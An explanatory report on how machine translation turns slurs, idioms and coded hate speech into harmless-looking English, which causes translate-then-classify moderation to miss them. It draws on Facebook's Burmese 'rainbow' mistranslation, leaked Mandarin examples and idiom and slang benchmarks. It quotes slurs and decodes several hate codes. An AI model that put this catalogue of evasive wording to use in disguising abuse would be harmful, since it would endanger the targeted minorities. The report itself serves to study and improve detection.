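# Slang, Euphemism and Coded Language That Machine Translation Turns into Harmless-Looking Text

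## How a post in one language comes to be judged in English

Social media companies have to decide whether posts in many languages break their rules against hatred, threats and abuse. The tools for this work best in English, so one established shortcut is to machine-translate a post into English and have an English-language program, or a person who reads English, judge the result. This works only if the translation preserves the harmful meaning, which may be lost when a post uses slang, idiom, euphemism or deliberately disguised wording.

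In August 2017 a Facebook user wrote a post in Burmese that told readers to kill every "kalar" they saw in Myanmar and leave none alive. "Kalar" is a pejorative for the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Some 700,000 Rohingya fled the country during the army crackdown that began that month. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reported that Facebook's translation tool turned the post into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar," which mentions neither killing nor the people targeted.

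The tool was for users who wanted to read Burmese posts in English. Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the "rainbow" translation doesn't show how the company moderated the post. Facebook switched the feature off on 28 August 2018, and a spokeswoman said the article and users' complaints had prompted the decision, according to Arab News' *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after anti-Rohingya posts* (2018). The feature was running again by January 2020.

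But Facebook did judge Burmese posts through English in other ways. Reuters found that before 2015, most of the people who reviewed Burmese content for the company spoke English. A former reviewer in Manila recalled that when a possible hate speech case came up, the staff would say they did not know the language and leave it to Facebook. Chris Tun, a consultant who helped Myanmar's government report posts to the company, said of Burmese material, "We had to translate it into English for them." The next section discusses a leaked Facebook document about reviewers who read posts in machine translation.

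### The two routes

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a comparison by researchers at Meta (Facebook's parent company) and two universities, treats an automated moderation system as a classifier with an optional translator in front of it. The classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. The system can either translate a post before classifying it (translate-then-classify) or classify it in its original language (in-language classification).

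Both routes start by identifying the language of the text. For Burmese, a program also has to identify the encoding, because most phones in Myanmar long used a font system called Zawgyi instead of the international standard, Unicode. The two assign different characters to the same numeric codes, so text typed in one looks garbled in the other. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* explains that the company's engineers trained a model on posts of known encoding to estimate which system a new post used, then converted everything to Unicode before it reached the classifiers. The estimate was less accurate for very short messages and comments.

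Language identification is similarly weak for languages with little written text. In *Lost in Translation*, a primer for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) put the rate of wrong language labels on web text at around 95% for many of these languages. A mislabeled post can go to the wrong translator or classifier, and is then unlikely to get a sensible score.

The post then takes one of two routes. In translate-then-classify, a machine translation system turns the post into English, and the classifier receives only the English. With in-language classification, the original wording goes to a classifier for that language or to a multilingual one trained on many languages together. Either way, the classifier returns a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the platform compares it with a threshold. A platform can also use two thresholds. For example, it might remove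 posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a person, and leave the rest alone.

Human review is the last step. Su (2018), writing for Facebook in *Update on Myanmar*, explained that the company's tools there flagged possible violations for reviewers in this way. By June 2018, Facebook had more than 60 Myanmar-language experts reviewing content. Posts that users report also go to review, so a post can reach a reviewer even if it scored low.

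Under translate-then-classify, every step after translation uses only the English text. If the rainbow sentence had been handled this way, its score would almost certainly have been low, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also have flagged a large share of ordinary conversation. An English-speaking reviewer who received it through a user's report would have seen a slightly odd remark about the weather. Someone who could read Burmese would have recognised the threat at once, but only if the post reached them and the original was on the screen. In-language classification avoids this loss because the word "kalar" reaches the classifier intact, but the classifier must have learned enough Burmese to interpret it.

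### What the translator and the classifier learn

A neural translator learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. During training, it receives the Burmese sentence, split into word fragments, and predicts the English one fragment by fragment. When it gives too low a probability to the fragment the human translator used, the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network to make that fragment more likely next time. The network ends up with a very large set of statistical associations between Burmese text and the English that tends to go with it. It has no dictionary entry for "kalar" that an editor could look up and correct.

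Few human-translated sentence pairs exist for Burmese and English. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission*, started with a small set and added text that existed in only one of the languages. Their methods included back-translation, in which a machine translates ordinary English sentences into Burmese and the resulting pairs join the training data, and self-training, in which the translator's own output becomes further training material. The system came first in both directions in that year's shared task. It beat the runner-up by more than 8 points, a large margin, on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human one. Still, neither method is likely to teach the system the meaning of a slur that never occurs in the human-translated pairs.

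Such slurs are probably rare in the clean text available for languages with little data. Nicholas and Bhatia note that this text often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings. People insult each other on Facebook in a different style. Facebook has similarly said that its posts are shorter and less formal than other web text, with slang, abbreviations and typos.

When a machine translator has no data for a word, it usually still produces fluent English. In January 2020 Facebook's tool turned the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, into an obscenity in translations from Burmese. The company explained that the name was missing from its Burmese data and that the system had guessed, according to The Wire's *Facebook Says Technical Error Caused Vulgar Translation of Chinese Leader's Name* (2020). Other Burmese words that began with similar sounds produced the same obscenity.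 "Kalar" may have become a rainbow in a similar way, but Facebook's reply to Reuters promised more accurate translations without explaining this one. People notice an unexpected insult, and an official visit drew attention to the one in Xi's name, but a threat translated into a pleasant sentence gives someone reading the English no reason to complain.

A toxicity classifier usually starts as a language model trained on a large amount of ordinary text to predict missing words from the words around them. Its developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of posts that people have labelled as toxic or not, so that it learns which wording goes with which label. Nicholas and Bhatia stress that such models learn how words are distributed, not what they mean. A model that has seen only formal English may never connect "brick", New York slang for very cold weather, with temperature.

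The same limit applies to hatred. An English classifier can learn from many labelled posts that a slur beside the word "kill" signals hatred. It has much less evidence when a translation renders the slur as a neutral noun. The classifiers in *Translate, then Detect* learned only from text that people had written themselves, but they had to score machine-translated English.

Labelling is the expensive part because somebody who knows the language has to read every post, and most labelling has been done in English. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) searched for hate speech datasets in eight languages widely used on social media and found 29 in English, 12 in Arabic, 7 each in Spanish and German, and 6 each in Turkish and French. In *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024), a broader review of datasets of hateful communication, almost two-thirds were in English. According to the review, researchers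 have an incentive to work in English because tools for collecting and processing it are easy to find, while a new language may need specialised resources, and because an English dataset has more potential users and brings its makers more attention.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. *From Languages to Geographies* found that the dominance of English declined over time, whereas *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found its share stable and suggested that different search methods might explain the disagreement. Neither result is much help for Burmese, which Nicholas and Bhatia class as a low-resource language, along with Amharic and Telugu. For such languages, the case for translate-then-classify is practical. A platform that lacks the labelled posts to train a good Burmese classifier can use an English one instead, but it then relies on the translator.

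### Harm, misses and false alarms

The labels need a definition of harm. Hate speech usually means an attack on people because they belong to a group, such as an ethnicity or a religion. Facebook's rules in 2018 covered "violent or dehumanising speech, statements of inferiority, or calls for exclusion or segregation" aimed at such groups. Hate speech need not be rude, and a calm paragraph arguing that a minority should lose its citizenship can qualify. Toxicity is a broader term for rude, abusive or insulting language, whoever the target is. It includes language that isn't hateful, such as one driver swearing at another. *Translate, then Detect* acknowledges that most evaluation datasets use the two terms almost interchangeably. This is awkward for coded language, which is often hateful but seldom rude.

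Once people have labelled a set of posts, anyone can count a system's errors. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | System flags it | System passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful post | 60 | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless post | 30 (false alarms) | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful post that the system passes as harmless. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless post that it flags. Some of the posts containing the word "kalar" that Facebook removed in 2017 were false alarms. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the system catches, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. If there are 100 harmful posts and the system flags 90 posts, 60 of them harmful, its recall is 60% and its precision is 67%. If a poor translation disguised 20 of those 60 harmful posts so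 that the system missed them, recall would drop to 40% and precision to 57%, even though the classifier had not changed.

Recall and precision both depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful posts but usually also flags more harmless ones. To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots recall against the share of harmless posts flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful post above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

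Suppose a system scores three harmful posts at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and two harmless ones at 0.4 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless post, the harmful post scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The only misranked pair is the harmful post at 0.2 and the harmless one at 0.4. If that harmful post is the one whose meaning was lost in translation, the system has a respectable AUC but still fails on the kind of post this report covers.

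All these figures also depend on whether the labellers read the original post or only its English translation. If they read only the translation, they would mark the rainbow post harmless, and the system's decision to pass it would count as correct.

Platforms often publish a different number that is easy to mistake for recall, the share of removed content that they found before anyone reported it. Su reported that for hate speech Facebook removed in Myanmar, this share was about 52% in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. The figure excludes hateful posts that nobody found, so it could rise while recall fell.

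### Myanmar in 2025 and 2026

Facebook's systems have changed considerably since then. Meta (2026) described newer enforcement systems that work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, where earlier ones covered about 80 languages, but did not specify whether the new systems translate posts first. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees complained in November 2026 that the company's AI moderation misses nuance, particularly outside English, while Meta cited tests in which the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans.

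Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) examines Facebook's moderation from outside the company. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group identified 232 public Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international human rights law to permit or require their restriction. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The group watched each post for a month without intervening, and 132 of them (57%) disappeared. It then reported the other 100. Facebook deleted 3 after the reports and 13 more after appeals, leaving 84 posts (36% of the original set) still up a month after reporting.

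Few of the posts called openly for violence. Human Rights Myanmar sorted them by form, and since almost two-thirds took more than one form, the shares add up to well over 100%:

| Form of hate speech | Share of the 232 posts |
|---|---|
| Slurs and mockery of a group's identity | 75% |
| Collective guilt (a whole group as criminals or terrorists) | 61% |
| Disinformation and fabricated context | 22% |
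| Dehumanisation | 14% |
| Gender-based degradation | 5% |
| Incitement to imminent physical harm | 1% |

The last row is an undercount because the group reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out. The group says including them would not have changed the order. It concludes that a system that looks mainly for explicit threats will miss much of this material.

The 57% is not Facebook's recall in Burmese. Human Rights Myanmar found the posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals from other organisations, and a keyword search finds only wording that the searcher already knows, so coded posts are probably under-represented. Some authors may also have deleted their own posts, and Facebook shows the same notice whenever a post becomes unavailable. The rejections are hard to interpret too, because most reports failed after exactly 96 or 120 hours and most appeals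 after exactly 156, so Facebook may have closed some without assessing the post. The group did not test translation, so its figures don't show how many of the 84 surviving posts, if any, stayed up because a person or system judged them in English.

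## What counts as a translation losing the harmful meaning

A translate-then-classify system can miss a harmful post for several reasons. The translator may get a word wrong, or it may translate every word correctly and still lose a meaning that only some readers know. The classifier may also misjudge an English sentence that most people would recognise as a threat. Better translation would fix only some of these misses, so measuring the loss requires a definition that separates them.

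Flattening occurs when informed readers of the original see harm but a fluent English reader who has only the translation sees none. Informed readers know the language, including the slang and codes of the community the post comes from. One person can be wrong about a slur, so a researcher would normally ask several and take the majority view. All the readers have to apply the same rule and see the same context, such as the thread the post replies to. Otherwise, a disagreement about the rule or a missing photograph could look like a loss in translation.

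Whether a translation loses the harmful meaning depends on how people read the two texts, not on a classifier's output. It also depends on the rule being applied. Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024), in *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, had the language model GPT-3.5 translate posts into English and then decide whether they were hostile to LGBTQIA+ people. Native speakers examined some of its mistakes. One Chinese post accused gay men of having no shame, but GPT-3.5 missed the abbreviation for "gay men" and wrote only "men who have no shame". This translation loses the harmful meaning under a rule against hatred of gay people, but not under a general rule against insults, because an English reader would still see the insult.

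### Flattening and its neighbours

A plain mistranslation gets the words wrong. It overlaps with flattening, but either can occur without the other. In an Italian post that Chan and colleagues examined, the writer insulted a man named Sala with *ricchione*, a southern Italian slur for gay men. GPT-3.5 wrote that Sala "is a rich man", apparently confusing the slur with *ricco*, the Italian for "rich". This is both a mistranslation and flattening. Translating "burn" as "boil" in a threat is only a mistranslation, because the threat is still obvious.

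A mistranslation can also make a harmless post look harmful. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation systems for 1,600 languages, defines added toxicity as a rise in toxicity from the source text to its translation. In its tests on 207 languages, fewer than 1.5% of translations showed added toxicity.

Flattening can occur without any translation error. In a comment that mixed English and Tamil, the writer asked a man whether he was "9", a number that doubles as a word for transgender people. GPT-3.5 translated this as "a 9 out of 10", which sounds like a compliment. The model added "out of 10", but a faithful "You're a 9, aren't you?" would be just as uninformative to most English readers. It would preserve the surface reading, which is what the words mean to someone who knows the language but not the code, and lose the coded reading, which is what they mean to people who share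 the code.

Softening keeps the topic of a post but weakens the insult or threat. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) scored Portuguese-language posts for toxicity without translating them, and cited earlier research which found that translation into English can lower the scores, particularly for highly toxic comments. A softened post counts as flattened only if the English reader no longer sees any harm. But even mild softening can change how a post is moderated. With an automatic removal threshold of 0.95, a fall in score from 0.97 to 0.90 could send a post to human review instead.

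A translation system can also refuse to translate a post. This is not flattening, because the English reader has no translation to misread. The platform can detect the missing translation and send the original to someone who knows the language. If the system returns a bland summary instead, the failure is much harder to notice.

Finally, a classifier can err on a good translation. Suppose the English text is "They should all be at the bottom of the sea." A person would probably recognise a wish for a group's death, but a classifier that relies on slurs and violent verbs might not. A better translator would not help here, because the translation already keeps the harmful meaning.

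### A substitution test

To find out why a system missed a post, a researcher can change the English text while keeping the classifier and its threshold fixed. The researcher first replaces the machine translation with a careful, literal translation by a person. If the classifier still passes the post, the researcher adds a gloss, a short explanation of the coded meaning.

| Machine translation | Literal human translation | Human translation with gloss | Likely cause of the miss |
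|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Flagged | Not needed | Mistranslation or softening |
| Passed | Passed | Flagged | Coded words that a literal translation cannot convey |
| Passed | Passed | Passed | The classifier |

A "literal" translation here is one that keeps the surface meaning. *Ricchione* is a slur to anyone who knows southern Italian slang, so a literal translation would use an English slur, which might be enough for the classifier to flag the post. The "9" would stay a number, so the classifier would probably need the gloss to flag it.

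The gloss should explain what the expression means without labelling the post hateful, because otherwise the classifier could copy that label. The researcher should also attach the same gloss to harmless posts, such as one rating a restaurant 9 out of 10. If the classifier flags those too, it is reacting to the words in the gloss.

The method comes from work on other systems with several parts. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a program that captioned photographs in three steps. One component listed the objects and activities it detected, another wrote possible captions, and the last ranked them. People corrected the output of one component at a time, and the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Fixing the detector improved the results by 18%, fixing the caption writer by 3%, and fixing the ranker by 27%,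 although the designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker.

Nushi and colleagues also found that a correction can make the final result worse. In one case, people removed a wrongly detected computer from the word list for a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The next component then scored a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person. Similarly, a classifier that has adapted to the quirks of machine translation might do worse on human translations. Errors can also be entangled. If a post contains both a mistranslated verb and a coded noun, for example, fixing only one may change nothing. The researcher can check for this by also adding the gloss to the machine translation.

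Researchers who study failures of AI agents use a similar definition of cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would turn failure into success. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that such a claim requires running the altered version, whereas many studies only infer the outcome from the record. The same objection applies to Chan and colleagues' error analysis. They list machine and human translations side by side but did not run the classifier on the human ones. GPT-3.5 would plausibly have flagged the post about Sala if the English had contained a slur, but they did not test this.

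A closer precedent is *Sentiment after Translation* (Salameh, Mohammad and Kiritchenko, 2015), which studied whether 1,200 social media posts in Levantine Arabic were positive, negative or neutral. At least ten people labelled each post in Arabic, in a human English translation and in a machine translation.

| Version that people read | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Arabic | 41.5% | 47.9% | 10.6% |
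| Human translation | 35.0% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| Machine translation | 36.2% | 36.5% | 27.3% |

The share of neutral labels doubled with human translation alone, so a human translation isn't a lossless baseline. The share of negative posts fell by about 5 points with human translation and by another 7 with machine translation. Negative sentiment is much broader than harm (a complaint about the weather is negative), so these figures don't measure flattening, but they show that the comparison is practical.

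### How flattening adds to the miss rate

Let f be the share of harmful posts that the translator flattens, and let m be the share of the other harmful posts that the classifier misses. If the system misses every flattened post, then

miss rate = f + (1 − f)m.

In a set of 1,000 harmful posts with f = 0.10 and m = 0.15, the translator loses the harmful meaning of 100 posts, and the system misses all of them. The other 900 translations are still recognisably harmful, but the classifier misses 15% of them, or 135. The total is 235 misses, a rate of 23.5%. Even a perfect classifier (m = 0) would miss the 100 posts that lost their harmful meaning, a rate of 10%.

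With these illustrative values, halving m would cut the miss rate to about 16.8%, while halving f would cut it to about 19.3%. Improving the classifier therefore helps more here, though it can't bring the rate below 10%. Which improvement helps more can change if people use more coded language. At f = 0.40, the system misses 49% of harmful posts, even though neither the translator nor the classifier has changed.

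Developers have to measure the miss rate, m, on translated posts. A rate measured on posts written in English will probably be too low, because translations contain softened insults and odd phrasing. Labellers have to judge the original posts, because if they read only the translations, they would count the 100 flattened posts as harmless and measure a miss rate of 15%.

The system can sometimes still catch a flattened post. Salameh and colleagues also ran an English sentiment classifier on the machine translations. Its labels matched those of the Arabic originals for 62.5% of posts, compared with 57.2% for people who read the same translations. The researchers explained that a classifier can learn from consistent mistranslations. Their translation system regularly turned an Arabic phrase meaning "God grant victory to" into "God forsake". Human readers took this as negative, but the classifier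 correctly labelled the posts as positive.

Part of this advantage may come from how rarely the classifier chose the neutral label. It labelled only about 1% of the machine translations neutral, while people labelled 27% of them neutral. Since few of the originals were neutral, avoiding that label made the classifier more likely to be right. An English classifier trained only on posts people wrote in English also could not have learned the patterns in the translator's output. Still, if a classifier catches a share c of flattened posts, the first term of the formula becomes f(1 − c). With c = 0.20, the miss rate in the example falls from 23.5% to 21.5%.

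### What a translation cannot add

There is a general limit on what any translator can do for the classifier behind it. Let H stand for whether a post is harmful, X for the original post and T for its translation. The mutual information between H and X, written I(H; X), is the average amount, in bits, by which reading the post reduces uncertainty about whether it is harmful. If the translator computes T from X alone, the data-processing inequality states that

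I(H; T) ≤ I(H; X).

A translation holds no more information about harm than the original post. Suppose a platform receives only two Burmese posts, equally often: the call to kill "kalar" and a real remark about a rainbow. The original wording shows which post is harmful, so it provides 1 bit of information about harm. If the translator produces the same English sentence for both, the translation provides 0 bits, and even the best classifier can only guess. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that the best possible classifier of processed data never makes fewer errors than the best possible classifier of the original data.

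The words "from X alone" matter because a translator that also sees the thread or the author's earlier posts may produce a translation with more information about harm than the post has by itself. In that case, a fair comparison would give the in-language classifier the same context. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, includes the same condition with the words "in the absence of additional information sources".

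The inequality doesn't prove that in-language classification is always better, because mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract, and a real classifier may extract much less. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with encryption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Given unlimited computation, anyone who knows the public key can recover the plain text from an encrypted message, so both versions hold the same information about the message's topic, but the encrypted version is useless to an ordinary reader. Decryption adds no information in the strict sense, but it greatly increases what Xu and colleagues call usable information, which a reader with limited abilities can turn into predictions.

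A translator with cultural knowledge can also make a coded meaning explicit. If it translates "9" as a word for a transgender person, the result can be very different for an English classifier that doesn't recognize the code, even though the translation adds nothing for a reader who already knows it.

Turgeman and Tirer also show that processing can help a classifier that learned from limited data. In their idealised problem, the classifier estimates the centres of two classes of points in a high-dimensional space from its training examples, then assigns each new point to the nearer centre. They prove that for any finite training set with equal numbers from each class, a suitable reduction in dimensions lowers the approximate error rate. The reduction keeps the difference between the classes and discards variation irrelevant to it. Their theorem doesn't cover translation, but they mention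 a simpler case that is closer to it. If a classifier is already trained, making new inputs more like its training data should trivially improve its performance. Translating a Burmese post for an English classifier has this effect.

A weak classifier working in the original language can do worse than an English one working on a translation, even though the original text contains more information. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) reports that five language models flagged between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts in English translation but passed them in the original Urdu. Those percentages count changes of verdict, so some of the flags may have been false alarms.

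The inequality does give a platform a reason to keep the original post alongside the translation.

### Four Mandarin posts from a leaked document

In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (February 2025), Lien and Vishwanath tested how people judged translations from one of Facebook's internal documents. The document is among the material that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource's *FBarchive*, a Harvard research lab received about 20,000 images from the leak that November and opened a searchable archive of them in 2023. Lien and Vishwanath date the document to 2022, which conflicts with Harvard having received the material in 2021.

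According to Lien and Vishwanath, the document shows that Facebook put borderline posts in other languages through Google Translate so that English-speaking reviewers could judge them. Facebook (2018) had said that its reviewers "aren't expected to rely on Google Translate". MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), which also drew on Haugen's documents, reported that moderators of Arabic posts sometimes relied on it. Neither account establishes how common the practice was.

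The document included four Mandarin posts with their English translations. Lien and Vishwanath showed the translations to people in the United States and the originals to native Mandarin speakers in Taiwan. They asked both groups whether each post violated rules against hate speech, violent and graphic content, nudity or sexual solicitation. One of the researchers, a native speaker, supplied each post's "real meaning", which the respondents did not see.

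| Original | Translation in the document | Meaning according to the researcher | Group more likely to see a violation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 猴里屎也 | "Monkey" | "You go die" | Mandarin readers | Yes |
| 賊婆 | "thief" | "Devious woman" | Mandarin readers | Yes |
| 陣頭、衣服脫掉就是流氓! | "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | "Zhentou, they are hooligans when taking clothes off!" | Mandarin readers | No |
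| 死忠粉絲阿 | "Die loyal fans" | "Dead Chung's fans" | English readers | Yes |

The survey also contained five harmless sentences, including a birthday greeting, to identify careless respondents. The researchers excluded anyone who saw violations in two or more of them. This left 175 of 274 English respondents and 88 of 100 Mandarin respondents. Elsewhere the paper gives the English sample size as 100, without explaining the difference. The exclusions may have affected the result, because they removed people who tended to answer "yes", and removed 36% of the English group but only 12% of the Mandarin group.

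Across all four posts, the English readers saw violations less often than the Mandarin readers (z = −4.42, p < .001). The gap was 4.42 times its estimated standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between samples like these. The calculation treats each person's four answers as independent, but they probably aren't, since some people are stricter than others. If each person's answers had been perfectly correlated, the standard error would double and z would be about −2.2, still just past the usual cutoff of −1.96. This flaw alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

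"Monkey" is the best candidate for flattening. The original characters make little sense in Mandarin, although the first does mean "monkey". They probably spell a phrase in Taiwanese Hokkien, a related language that people sometimes write with characters chosen for their sound. Language Log's *Hokkien in Sino-Japanese script* describes a similar phrase, popular on T-shirts, that knowing the standard characters doesn't help anyone understand. A translator who recognised the Hokkien could write "You go die" without a gloss, so the likely cause is plain mistranslation. A significant difference between the groups also isn't enough to meet the definition, which requires most Mandarin readers to see a violation and most English readers to see none. Some Americans may have taken "Monkey" as a racial insult.

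The other posts fit less well. "Thief" loses the contempt for a woman, which looks more like softening. It's also doubtful that calling someone a devious woman broke any of the listed rules. The third translation omits the *zhentou*, troupes that perform in Taiwanese temple processions, but keeps the accusation. "Die loyal fans" seems to add toxicity, because the English begins with what looks like an order to die, while Taiwanese readers may have seen only enthusiasm. The Mandarin phrase ordinarily means "die-hard fans", and the researcher's reading probably depends on a pun on a name.

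A more serious problem for the comparison is that the two groups differed in nationality as well as in the text they read. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), a study of posts that combined images and text, annotators from the United States labelled about 51% of the posts as hate speech, while Chinese annotators labelled about 63% of the same posts as hate speech. Taiwanese respondents might differ from both, but a gap of this size could produce a result like Lien and Vishwanath's without any loss in translation. Four posts from a document about borderline content also cannot provide an estimate of f.

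A third group, of Americans who read "You go die", could have separated the two explanations. If they had judged it about as harshly as the Taiwanese respondents judged the original, the translation would have been the likely cause of the gap. If they had been as lenient as the Americans who read "Monkey", a difference in how respondents in the two countries apply the rules would have been the more likely cause.

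## Idiom, slang and dialect: when the translator takes words literally

Most words in a post have their usual meaning, so a machine translator that has learned the most common English for each phrase is right most of the time. It gets idioms wrong because an idiom's meaning doesn't follow from its individual words. Slang is difficult because people give old words new senses, or coin words after the translator's training data ends. Dialect, mixed languages and informal spelling are difficult because words written that way are rare in the training data. The output is usually fluent English, but it gives the literal sense, or a guess based on it, instead of what the writer meant.

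### Idioms

*Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) includes a sentence about oil producers and the dollar that ends with the idiom 项庄舞剑意在沛公, literally "Xiang Zhuang dances with a sword, his mind on the Lord of Pei". In a famous story, Xiang Zhuang performs a sword dance at a banquet in order to kill a guest, the Lord of Pei. Chinese speakers use the phrase for a harmless-looking act that is really an attack on somebody.

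The machine translation was "Xiang Zhuang's sword dance is aimed at Pei Gong". The words are right, but a reader who doesn't know the story won't know that they refer to a concealed attack. The loss matters little here, because the same sentence says that the oil producers "stab the US dollar". If someone used the idiom about a minority's charity work, the accusation would be lost in English.

Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, examined how models process idioms when translating from English into seven European languages. The models used the Transformer, the dominant network design in machine translation. Its encoder turns each source word into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words, and its decoder uses those lists to write the translation. When a model translated an idiom such as "kick the bucket" by its meaning, the encoder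 generally linked the idiom's words more strongly to one another and less to the rest of the sentence than when the model translated it word for word, as if the phrase were a single word. The decoder also relied less on the idiom's noun. Idioms are much rarer than the words they contain, so a model has few chances to learn this grouping.

The models translated figurative idioms word for word in 76% to 82% of cases, depending on the target language. The researchers counted a translation as word for word if it rendered even one key word literally, and they did not check whether the result was wrong.

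*Evaluating Machine Translation Performance on Chinese Idioms with a Blacklist Method* (2017) used a stricter rule and reported a much lower figure for Chinese into English. Of 1,194 sentences, a leading system of the time got the idiom wrong in about 46%, but only 12% were wrong because it translated the idiom literally.

*Automatic Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) automated this kind of count. A program looks up each word of the idiom in a bilingual dictionary and discards any translation that also appears in a human translation of the sentence. If the machine's output contains one of the remaining words, the program counts a literal error. For "kick the bucket" in French, those words would include *seau* ("bucket").

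Language models do better, though idioms still cause many errors. Yang and colleagues had nine systems translate 100 Chinese sentences into English, 25 each from news, Wikipedia, the wider web and the social network Weibo. Native Chinese speakers judged how each system handled the idiom. GPT-4 did best, but still made errors in 28% of cases. More than 80% of its news translations were good, compared with only about 60% of its social media translations. Google Translate translated the idiom literally in 9 of the 25 social media sentences (36%), a rough figure because the sample is small.

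Across all nine systems, 452 of the 900 translations had a fault:

| Fault | Number of translations |
|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 128 |
| Only part of the idiom translated | 105 |
| Literal | 90 |
| Idiom missing from the output | 74 |
| Other or several faults | 55 |

Literal translation therefore made up a fifth of the faults. Omitting an insulting idiom can make a post look just as harmless as translating it literally. However, none of these studies selected hateful sentences, so their error rates do not estimate how often translation makes harmful posts look harmless.

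Short posts, such as two-word comments, make it harder to tell whether an idiom is literal or figurative because they give a translator little context. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that models asked what an idiom meant without any context leaned systematically towards either figurative or literal readings.

### Slang

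When a word gains a slang meaning, its older meaning is often still far more common, and a machine translator may use that one instead. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 people who build language tools or harmful-content detectors, mostly for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. A researcher who works on Tamil told them that people in India use "shuttlecock" as a derogatory term for Muslim women who wear the burqa.

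Suppose someone comments in Tamil, "Another shuttlecock at the bus stop." The translator's training data links the word almost entirely with badminton, so the English output would very probably say "shuttlecock." A classifier would receive what looks like a remark about lost sports equipment, while Tamil readers who know the slang would recognize an insult to a woman for her religion.

Slang also changes after the training data ends. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate favours an outdated form of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, over newer variants such as Shembeteng. Another Swahili specialist said that hateful language changed between two Kenyan elections, with people in 2022 adapting *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do") from a popular song instead of relying on the coded word they had used in 2007–08. A translator trained on data up to 2021 could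 translate the song's words but not convey their new use.

#### SlangDIT

A translator has to notice slang before it can choose the right sense. In *SlangDIT*, Liang, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 25,000 English sentences from film subtitles and their Chinese translations. A model had to find the slang term, explain it in Chinese and then translate the sentence. In one example, a speaker has "always carried a torch for Oldsmobiles", meaning he or she has long been fond of the cars. The phrase needs a different translation in another example, where an athlete carries a real torch at the Olympics.

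The harder of the two test sets contains 1,165 sentences whose slang terms also have other meanings. The table gives results for four models. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so a model scores well only if both are high. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the translations.

| Model | Finding the slang (F1) | Translation (BLEU) | GPT-4o's rating of the translation |
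|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-preview | 18.8 | 10.3 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 51.4 | 12.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on the three tasks | 80.1 | 19.2 | 79.6 |
| SlangOWL-14B, trained to reason through them | 89.6 | 21.4 | 82.4 |

Although QwQ is a reasoning model and the largest of the four, it found the fewest slang terms. SlangOWL learned from written reasoning about whether a phrase was slang, what it could mean and which meaning fitted the sentence. Asking a model without this training to do the same tasks was not enough. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 79.7 when asked only to translate, and about 4 points lower when it also had to find and explain the slang.

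When SlangOWL found and explained a term correctly, 88% of its translations were good, compared with 19% when it didn't. This fits the idea that understanding slang leads to better translation, though some sentences may be easier at every stage. The table probably also exaggerates SlangOWL's lead, because language models produced most of the labels for both training and testing, and SlangOWL could learn their conventions. The untrained models often identified a slang phrase but explained it badly.

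The researchers removed offensive sentences before building the dataset, so it does not measure how often insults lose their force.

#### Translating Chinese social media

In *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 22 systems on posts from a Chinese social platform. Professional translators put the posts into Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian. English was not a target language, so the results apply only indirectly to translate-then-classify.

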